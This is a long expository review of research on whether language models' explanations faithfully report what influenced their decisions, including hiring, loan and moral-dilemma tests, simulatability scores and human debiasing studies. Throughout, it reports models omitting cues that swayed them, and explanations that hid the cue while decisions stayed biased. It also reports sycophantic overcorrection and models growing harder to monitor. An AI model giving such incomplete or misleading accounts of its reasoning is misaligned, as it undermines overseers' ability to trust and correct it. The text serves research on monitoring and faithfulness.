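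Chance creates a problem in the other direction, because each version ran only once and some decisions would have changed even if the attribute had no effect. Suppose that in the example of the 100 applications, the remark never hurts an applicant, so the 2 lost acceptances are random. Chance would probably have produced about 2 of the 14 gains too, leaving 12 real effects among the 16 changes. A model with perfect knowledge of its own biases would then mention the remark in only 75 per cent of the changed decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the loan decisions that changed, and chance could explain a rate that low only if most of the changes were random.

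### How the wording of the question changes the answer

Nobody asked the loan and hiring models about any particular cue when they explained their decisions. When someone does ask, whether a model names a cue can depend more on the wording of the question than on whether the cue had any effect. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small study with preregistered predictions, gave two Claude models 30 estimation problems with an implausible number in each prompt. One prompt included the claim that some sources put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the real figure. When asked to list anything that "could bias" the estimate, the models named the planted number almost every time. When asked what had actually changed the estimate, they named it in 8.9 per cent of responses if they listed influences first and 5 per cent if they gave the estimate first.

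When asked what could bias their estimates, the models were correct to name the planted number, since an implausible figure could bias an estimate whether or not it did. But they named it nearly every time, so their answers did not show which estimates it had moved. Asking what had changed the estimate was more informative. The estimate moved at least 15 per cent towards the planted number in 24 of the 360 responses, and the models named the number in 10 of those and in about 15 of the other 336. So when a model named the number in answer to this second question, the estimate had moved that far about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the first question.

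This is a single independent result, based on only 24 cases in which the estimate moved. In most of the problems where the planted number had a clear effect, the models repeated it as their answer, which is easier to notice than a small shift toward it.

Wording also changes what models report in larger studies, but there is less evidence that better wording makes the reports accurate. Zhou and colleagues told models to name information only if the answer would have changed without it. This did not help the open models they tested, and balanced accuracy was 0.51 in their main comparison.

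*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that take both images and text what they would answer if one of the two were missing, then removed that input to check. The original prompt included a reminder that the model could repeat its current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When this reminder was deleted, the median share of answers that the models expected to be different rose from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent on a dataset about films. Even so, the models mostly underestimated how much they depended on the missing input. In 52 of 64 comparisons using alternative wordings, more answers changed than the models had predicted, and in only 4 did fewer change.

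### Why a model leaves out an influence

A model might leave out the manager's remark because nothing in its activations represents that the remark affected the decision. It might also have that information and not report it, or treat the remark as too minor to mention. The omission alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, but other observations can help distinguish them.

Rerunning the decision is the best way to check whether an influence was minor. If the remark raises a candidate's chance of acceptance from 45 to 55 per cent, it will sometimes change the decision, but an explanation based on the candidate's qualifications is still mostly right. If it raises the chance from 5 to 95 per cent, the influence is clearly not minor. Zhou and colleagues counted a suggestion as influential only if the model rarely gave the same answer without it, so small effects probably explain few of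 the omissions they found.

Comparing the chain of thought with the final answer can show that a model registered a cue and then left it out of the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. In its 819 cases, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 per cent of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers.

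These figures show that models often notice a hint, but not that they notice its influence. Some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", could appear for other reasons, and some models would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that a chain of thought may mention a hint only when checking the answer against it, after the answer has been reached. It also argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be a fair defence of the reasoning, but someone who wants a bias report still needs to know about the hint.

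A model that Zhou and colleagues trained to acknowledge influences in its chain of thought provides better evidence of unreported information. Its acknowledgements in the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, while the statements in its final answers stayed at 0.50, which is chance level.

Instructions can also make models mention an influence less often without removing the influence. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland added an instruction of the sort developers might use to reduce bias, the share of influenced choices in which the chain of thought revealed the remark fell from 16 to 5 per cent, but the remarks still changed the models' choices. The instruction may have led the models to treat the remarks as too minor to discuss, or just to stop writing about them. Either way, if an employer told a model to focus on qualifications, its explanations could look less biased even though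 its decisions were no fairer.

To find out whether a model has information about whether the remark changed its decision, researchers would have to examine its activations. They could train a probe on the activations from applications that contain the remark and test whether it can separate the decisions that the remark changed from those it did not. The probe might succeed just by spotting borderline candidates, so it would have to do better than a classifier that sees only the applications. Even then, the result would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model can use it in a report. If the probe failed, the information might be missing or stored in a form too complex for a simple probe to read.

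Researchers can also trace how an influence reaches the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a way to compute the answer from only the chain of thought or only the original prompt, by blocking the model's access to the other. If a remark in the prompt changes the decision even when the model can't use the chain, the influence does not need to pass through the written reasoning. An influence can also pass through the chain without being named there. Arcuschin and colleagues describe two versions of a loan application that differed only in the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, but neither chain cited religion.

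Models reveal an influence more often when they need written reasoning to act on it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland rewrote some remarks so that a model had to connect several scattered facts to tell which option the remarks counted against. Detection of the remarks' influence rose from 12 to 51 per cent, but about half of the influenced choices were still missed. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so fewer influences may require written reasoning in future.

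## Whether a model's explanation predicts its other decisions

With planted cues, researchers test an explanation against one influence at a time, and only against influences they think to plant. They can also test an explanation as a whole. If a model has truthfully explained a decision, someone who reads the explanation should get better at predicting what the model decides in similar cases. Suppose the screening model rejects a candidate and writes that two years of experience are too few for the job. A reader would expect it to accept the same candidate with six years. If the model rejects her again, the reason it gave was wrong or incomplete.

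### Measuring what an explanation adds

*Simulatability* is how well a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In *forward simulation*, the observer predicts the model's answer from the question and the explanation. This is often too easy, because the explanation reveals the answer. In *counterfactual simulation*, the observer sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of the question.

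The observer, who is usually another language model, might predict well without any explanation. Researchers therefore have the observer make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation, and take the difference as the *simulatability gain*:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

The same gain is more impressive when there was less room to improve. The *normalised simulatability gain* allows for this:

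normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30, meaning the explanation removed 30 per cent of the observer's errors. A rise from 90 to 93 per cent also scores 0.30, even though it means only three more correct predictions in 100. A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative score means the observer would have done better without it. When the observer is already right nearly every time, a few lucky guesses can change the score a lot.

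*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses prediction, measured by the normalised score, as a stand-in for faithfulness because nobody can directly observe the computation that an explanation is supposed to describe. But an explanation can predict decisions well and still be wrong about their cause. A recruiter who prefers older candidates might say she values experience, which would correctly predict most of her decisions because older candidates usually have more of it.

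### Results for 18 models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced the normalised score and applied it to 18 models. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about people, such as patients with suspected heart disease or employees who might resign. The researchers turned each record into a short description and asked the models for a yes-or-no prediction. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

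For the six sets of records, the second question in each pair came from another record in the same set, which differed from the first record in at most two features. Earlier researchers had often changed one feature at a time, which can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

Five language models acted as observers and predicted each model's other decisions. Explanations improved the observers' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table gives five examples, and its last column shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

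| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained their decisions poorly, but among larger models, size made little difference. Gemma 3 4B scored highest, though it is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Extra reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and did not help GPT-5.2.

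No explanation could have scored 100 per cent, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible score for two models by asking each question many times. It was 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35 per cent, so randomness accounts for about a third of the gap between Qwen's score and 100 per cent, and about a seventh of Gemma's.

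Some of the gain may have little to do with how accurately an explanation describes the model's reasons. Without an explanation, the observers tended to assume that an altered question must have a different answer. When the model had given the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the observer, compared with 12 to 20 per cent when they saw the explanation. An explanation that lists several reasons, most of which still apply to the new case, could correct this habit even if it is vague about which reason mattered.

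The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations given with high confidence raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for those given with low confidence. But high-confidence answers were correct less often than low-confidence ones (57 per cent against 68 per cent). A model's confidence may therefore predict whether it will decide consistently better than it predicts whether the model is right.

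### Explanations that mislead every observer

Between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can carry on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to carry on. Claude explained that the car should not take active measures to harm people, and GPT-5.2 gave much the same reason. But when the researchers swapped the genders, so that carrying on would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, both models chose to swerve.

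The men died in both versions, and neither model's explanation for its first choice included gender as a reason. This is worse than leaving out a cue, because the models' choices also did not follow the principle given in their explanations. But each model answered each version only once, so this pair alone does not show that either model regularly favours women.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and explained that managers were well paid. Its explanation also discussed the gender pay gap, but not race or marital status. The model predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job did not earn more than $50,000. The two women differed in both race and marital status, so the pair cannot show which difference changed the prediction.

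The rate of misleading explanations includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, and cases where the model's answer changed by chance, so it doesn't exactly measure how often the explanation caused the observers' error.

Mayne and colleagues also found that, in the income dataset, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age made no difference. They conclude that models mostly have trouble putting the relevant factors into words and are not hiding social bias. This is weak evidence against hidden racial bias if race seldom changed the answer, because the explanations then had little influence of race to leave out.

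In the same study, explanations were least useful on the subjects where people most want a bias report. Averaged over all the models, the normalised gain was 42.8 per cent on diabetes but only 6.0 per cent on the dilemmas, which vary details such as the victims' gender, age and social status. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on questions written to reveal social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4 per cent and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9 per cent.

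### Explanations by other models

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
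| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a sales employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined the company, while Claude's focused on her low pay for her age and education. In the altered version, she had been there three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when given that model's own explanation and wrongly when given the other model's.

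The advantage is statistically clear but small. Explanations by other models produced 88 to 95 per cent of the normalised gain. For GPT-5, where the difference was largest, observers made about one more correct prediction in 100 with the model's own explanation than with another model's.

### Tracing unexpected behaviour to its cause

These datasets consist of tidy records, and the list of possible causes is short, but ordinary conversations with chatbots are messier. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for causes in such conversations.

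1. Run the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. The investigator also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and this question stays fixed.
3. Let the investigator edit the prompt, run the model another 30 times and measure how much the behaviour changes. It typically tries 10 to 15 edits, including some that test rival explanations.
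4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's conclusion.

In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B explained a short function in an animation script. The function multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down and adds a second, so with 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. The script's author had named the two numbers "max" and "min". Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the numbers "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30.

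Further edits strengthened the case. The names "upper" and "lower" produced errors 57 per cent of the time. Gemma still made the mistake in 73 per cent of responses when a comment in the code explained what the numbers did. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, so the surrounding code was not the cause.

Another case closely resembles the stocking experiment. A reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and the reason given in its chain of thought was the programme's popularity. When the investigator moved the programme to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

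An investigation with 30 responses per edit costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study. This makes it practical to look for biases no one has suspected. However, the investigator still has to notice that something is odd, and would probably miss a small preference that shows up only across many applications.

### Whether reading activations helps

The results of these experiments can also test methods that explain a model by its internal workings. Karvonen and colleagues used the results to write claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The true claims came from edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and the false ones from edits that had changed it by 15 or less. An observer read the conversation and gave the probability that each claim was true.

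Some observers could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes descriptions of them. A *sparse autoencoder* splits them into many simpler features, each with a short label. The scores below, based on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, give the chance that an observer rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

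| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. The tools usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder described that link in three of the 479 claims where the edit mattered.

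The observer then had to guess the cause, sometimes wrongly. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the observer had leaned towards the right answer.

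The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find habits that researchers deliberately trained into models. Those habits often appear in the activations as out-of-place content, much like an injected concept, whereas the cause of an ordinary bias is already in the prompt.

### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues next used the experiments as training data. After a model responded to a prompt, they asked it whether a certain edit would have changed its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

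The training carried over to planted cues, which it had not targeted. In one test, users described a personal dispute and added their own view of who was to blame. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model always answered no before training. Afterwards, it answered yes in just 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in none of the others.

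If the screening model did as well as Qwen3-8B on the 100 job applications, it would flag about 13 of the 16 decisions that the manager's remark changed and 8 of the 84 that it did not, so about three in five of its flags would be right. An observer who assumed that the remark never mattered would correctly predict 84 of the decisions the model makes without the remark. With the model's flags, the observer would get 89 right, a normalised gain of 5/16, or 0.31. Real applications would probably be harder, because the test left out cases where the cue had a moderate effect.

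Training the models to explain their verdicts in their own words was less successful. The trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had affected its verdict and in 82 per cent of those where it had not, so its explanations barely distinguished the two. The larger model did better, with 61 and 31 per cent.

When the behaviour came from ordinary conversations, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict it but misled strong observers, who could already predict well from the conversation alone. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

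### Two answers on privileged access

Mayne and colleagues conclude from the comparison between models that a model has privileged access to facts about itself. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such access. They used the design of Binder and colleagues, in which the target model and a second model are trained on the same record of the target's behaviour, and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples each. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

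Both results can be true because the outsiders were so different. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the outside model had never studied the target and was explaining its own answer, which was identical to the target's. Similarly, a recruiter's account of why she rejected a candidate will usually fit her other decisions better than the account of a colleague who rejected the same candidate for different reasons. But she may still know no more about her decisions than a colleague who has read thousands of them.

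The advantage also doesn't require a model to observe itself. If GPT-5.2 treats a short time in the job as the main warning sign, it can use that view both to predict a resignation and to explain the prediction. The explanation will match the prediction even if the model has no record of how it reached it. A near-identical model might explain GPT-5.2's answers just as well, but Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations only with those from other model families. Their result shows that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model, but not that the model has privileged access in the sense that Song and colleagues require.

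The negative result is also tentative. Karvonen and colleagues note that other researchers found privileged access with the same two models on planted cues. They suggest that because the behaviour was so varied, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and an advantage might appear only with more training.

Other evidence is also divided. Zeng and colleagues had Llama explain Qwen's behaviour and Qwen explain Llama's, and found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more favourable result. While models were being trained on fixed descriptions of their behaviour, that behaviour drifted away from the descriptions. Their self-predictions matched the new behaviour better than the descriptions did, even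 though the models had not been trained on the change.

The results of the two main studies conflict more seriously on whether ordinary explanations help at all. Karvonen and colleagues gave five observers explanations by untrained models, and none of the observers improved. The researchers suggest that explaining odd behaviour in conversations may be harder than explaining yes-or-no judgements about tidy records. Their observers also had more information to begin with. Even without an explanation, they saw the model's full response, which may already contain most of its reasons, while the observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues saw only its answer.

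### The choice of related cases

A gain also depends on which other cases the observer has to predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared seven ways of altering a yes-or-no question, such as replacing a key word or adding a relevant fact. The gain varied with the method, and no method produced the largest gain for every model and observer. Mayne and colleagues found that the score fell as they allowed more features to change between the two cases.

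The choice of related cases matters even more for bias. Suppose an employer tests the screening model's explanations on pairs of applications that differ in experience and education but contain no manager's remark. An explanation that cites only experience and education could score close to 1, even though the remark would change 16 decisions in 100. A high score is evidence about a bias only if the related cases vary the cue. The employer therefore has to suspect the cue beforehand or vary enough features to include it.

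### What the observer already knows

Explanations improve a stronger observer's predictions less than a weaker one's. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern, with gains of 11 to 12 points for their three weaker observers and about 5 for the other two. Scores from studies with different observers are therefore hard to compare.

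People benefited much less. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, and explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of only 5 per cent. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. The study is small, but it suggests that people who judge bias reports by reading them may become much more confident with almost no gain in accuracy.

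An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's answers by supplying facts about the task instead of facts about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had models answer questions about a passage, then had an observer predict the models' answers to other questions about it. Llama's chain of thought raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama, and by 18.2 points on average when it was predicting other models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted.

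Fluent writing added little in that study. Using a fixed template to quote the sentence that most influenced the model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When another model turned the selected evidence into a fluent explanation, the gain was only about 2 points.

### Examples that move the report

Prompts for self-reports often include examples of the kind of answer the researcher wants. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (Konrad, 2026) tested how much these examples affect the report, using three small open models and vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm.

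Konrad first recorded how a model answered questions when one of these vectors, such as joy, was active. He then asked the same model, without the vector, to report what it would answer under joy. Some of the prompts included example answers from a different emotion, such as anger. Konrad compared the words in each report with the model's real answers under both emotions. A positive score means the report was closer to the answers under the wrong emotion, and a negative score means it was closer to those under the right one.

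The three models scored between −0.025 and −0.012 without examples, and between 0.030 and 0.114 with four examples from the wrong emotion. The question was still about joy, so the examples should not have changed an accurate report. The effect disappeared when the models first had to correctly identify the examples as coming from the other emotion. When the prompt falsely labelled the examples as belonging to the emotion in question, two of the three models shifted their reports towards the examples.

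Konrad argues that accuracy under a single prompt cannot show where a report comes from, because a model that draws on its own state and one that copies the examples can give identical answers. Only changing the examples can distinguish them. The argument seems right, but the experiment is a weak test of good self-reports because these models had little self-knowledge for the examples to override. Their real answers under the right emotion scored between −0.957 and −0.751, so even without examples the reports were only slightly in the right direction.

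An employer could run a similar check on a bias report. If the instructions include a sample reflection about deferring to managers, the employer could replace it with one about favouring graduates of a famous university. If the model then reports favouring those graduates instead of deferring to managers, but its decisions stay the same, the reports came from the sample.

### Causes that no clean edit isolates

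All these tests need an edit that changes the suspected cause and little else. Karvonen and colleagues started with 4,433 claims about Gemma and kept 1,294 for their main test. They dropped claims if the mechanism was vague, the edits changed several things at once or the results did not repeat. They also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. The tools did no better on the full set, but even the full set contains only causes that an investigator could test by editing a prompt.

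Some important causes can't be changed on their own. For example, developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Any edit that makes a prompt look less like a test also changes its content, so either difference could explain a change in behaviour. Job applications have the same problem. Replacing an applicant's name to change their apparent race may also change their apparent class and age, while their school and address still hint at the original race.

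A model's own report matters most in cases like these, but a model's good record elsewhere may not carry over to them. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of 33.7 per cent across the seven datasets, but −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas alone.

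## Whether reflecting makes a judgement less biased

A recruiter can correctly report that a manager's remark swayed them and still leave the decision unchanged. They can also lose the bias without ever noticing it, for example because the employer starts deleting such remarks from the files. Evaluators therefore have to check correction separately from reporting, by comparing the reasoner's judgement with the one they would have made without the cue.

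A cue can also affect one part of a judgement but not another. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes a mock trial in which jurors learned something unflattering about a defendant and were then told to ignore it because it was inadmissible. They thought the defendant was more aggressive than other participants did, but they were no more likely to convict. These jurors could have truthfully reported that the information affected them, even though their verdicts needed no correction.

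### Asking for fairness and asking for the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways of making people less biased. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite of what they believed, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. They ran one experiment on how people assess new evidence on social issues and another on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair.

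The instruction to be fair also put more pressure on people to appear unbiased, so a wish to please the experimenters can't easily explain the result. A better explanation may be that considering the opposite only requires people to think about the case, while following an instruction to be fair requires them to find a bias in their own thinking. In a version that Axt and To describe, people who had judged a scientific study asked themselves whether they would have thought as well of it if it had reached the opposite conclusion. A recruiter could likewise ask, "Would two years of experience seem enough if the manager disliked this candidate?"

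There are several theories of why this works. People may settle midway between their first view and the opposite one, or become less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would moderate sound judgements as well as biased ones. Axt and To also report evidence of real gains in accuracy. When people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, they did better by averaging their own guess with that of an imagined person who disagreed with them. Imagining someone who agreed helped less.

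In a study about what makes a good firefighter, thinking of an alternative explanation helped only if people found the alternative believable. Axt and To knew of no studies that had applied this method to discrimination between social groups, so using it in hiring is still an extrapolation.

People may benefit more if someone else makes the opposing case. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 251 people false information, retracted it, and measured how far their opinions returned to their starting point. Explaining why an alternative might be true had a medium effect, as did training about the bias. Counter-speech, which takes more work to provide but less to receive, had a very large effect.

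### Having to justify a judgement

People might try harder to be unbiased if they have to justify their judgement to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it increases it. Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said that people become more self-critical when they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, provided they aren't under pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

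Each condition removes a way to avoid thinking critically. People who know what their audience thinks can adopt its view, and people who have committed to a decision can spend their effort defending it. When people don't know the audience's view and haven't made up their minds, their best preparation is to look for objections before deciding.

Most reflection requirements do not meet these conditions. A student usually writes the reflection after making the judgement, for a teacher whose marking criteria list what a good answer contains. This encourages the student to write what the teacher wants, but gives them little reason to have judged differently.

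Accountability can also make people consider more information, which helps only if the information is relevant. In one experiment that Axt and To describe, groups chose an employee for a home for young offenders, using 16 facts about each applicant. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining their decision considered more of the facts and did so more consistently. But Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite other research in which accountability made people more easily distracted by weak evidence. A recruiter who has to show that they considered everything in the file may give more weight to the manager's remark.

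Tetlock and Mellers also distinguish accountability for how people reach a judgement from accountability for whether it turns out to be right. People accountable only for their process may put their effort into looking rigorous, while those accountable only for results may be blamed for bad luck or find ways to make their record look better. Employers who want less biased hiring also have trouble measuring results, because they never learn how the rejected candidates would have done.

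### Training people to avoid biases

In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) compared methods of making people think more carefully. They randomly assigned 3,667 UK adults to 18 conditions and gave them five puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

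The table gives each method's effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Method | Effect compared with no help (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Longer training, with explanations and a written summary | 0.58 |
| Short training, with three practice questions and the answers | 0.31 |
| Explaining each answer in writing | 0.19 |
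| Earning money for each correct answer | 0.18 |
| Waiting at least 20 seconds before answering | 0.02 |
| An instruction to rely on reason | 0.01 |

People who had the longer training averaged about 3.2 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.2 for those with no help. Neither waiting nor being told to use reason made a detectable difference, although of these methods they are the closest to asking someone to reflect.

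Two other groups answered each puzzle twice, first within five seconds and then after at least ten seconds to reconsider. In the standard version, the average rose from about 1.6 to 2.1 correct answers. People who answered only once, with no time limit, had averaged 2.2, so reconsidering had only made up for the rushed start. Comparing only the first and second answers would therefore overstate the benefit of reflection.

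The participants took the test straight after the training, and a reminder to reconsider appeared with every puzzle. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, looked for lasting effects. They taught 100 Hungarian students about ten biases in three-hour sessions, while 54 others had no training. For some biases, the students heard an explanation, saw examples and learned ways to avoid the bias. For the rest, they also compared stories that looked different but contained the same error, and planned how to avoid it in their own lives.

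Four weeks later, the students who had compared stories did significantly better than those with no training on statistical errors, such as trusting a small sample too much, but the students who had only learned about the errors did not. The trained students did not improve significantly on overconfidence, anchoring (being drawn towards a number one has just seen) or the other biases tested. The groups were too small to rule out modest benefits, and one question per bias is a crude measure. Despite these limited gains, 46 per cent of the trained students said they had made some everyday decision differently because of what they had learned.

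Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Axt and To describe training in which people made a biased judgement, saw how biased it was and watched experts explain the error. Business students who had this training later did better on a case study that tends to produce the same bias. Weather forecasters are very accurate about the chance of rain, but in one study they were more overconfident than university students about general knowledge. They get quick, clear feedback on their forecasts, which recruiters seldom get on their hiring decisions.

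Feedback may also reduce social biases. Axt and To report that practice with feedback reduced discrimination based on physical attractiveness, while paying people to be accurate had no effect. This fits Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias, since people who are paid have a motive to correct their bias but don't learn its size or direction.

### Overcorrection

In the example of the 100 job applications, the model accepts 50 candidates without the manager's remark and 62 with it. Suppose the employer tells it to resist the remark and it then accepts 40. These include 38 of the 50 it would have accepted without the remark and 2 of the 50 it would have rejected. The remark's net effect has changed from 12 more acceptances to 10 fewer, so a manager's praise now lowers a candidate's chances.

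The number of decisions that differ from those made without the remark has fallen only from 16 to 14. The model can't identify which acceptances the remark caused, so it has become stricter with every candidate the manager likes. This removes most of the undeserved acceptances, but also 12 sound ones. An employer who saw only that the model had stopped favouring these candidates might think the instruction had worked.

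Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) reminded people of the task that had brought certain traits to mind, and their judgements of someone then shifted away from those traits instead of towards them. This reversal is similar to the one in Wilson and Brekke's case of the stranger rated for kindness.

Christian and Mazor found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 when they tested it for *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and always showed the model both sides in full, changing only which was labelled "my side" and which "their side". GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher on average when it was the user's. When the researchers told the model not to be sycophantic, its support was 5.94 logits lower for the user's position. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, favoured the user's position by 16.10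 logits at baseline and by more than 11 under every instruction.

### Comparing a model with its blind self

In their experiment on race and gender, Christian and Mazor wrote each decision in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, in addition to the blind version. The table gives the average distance in logits between a model's answers and its blind answers under each instruction they tried.

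| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All of these instructions moved the answers further from the blind ones. The worst was to ask the models what they would have decided without the information, which is in effect what many reflection requirements do. It made them much more likely to say yes, especially when their blind answer was no. The first three instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but both models continued to favour Black people under all of them.

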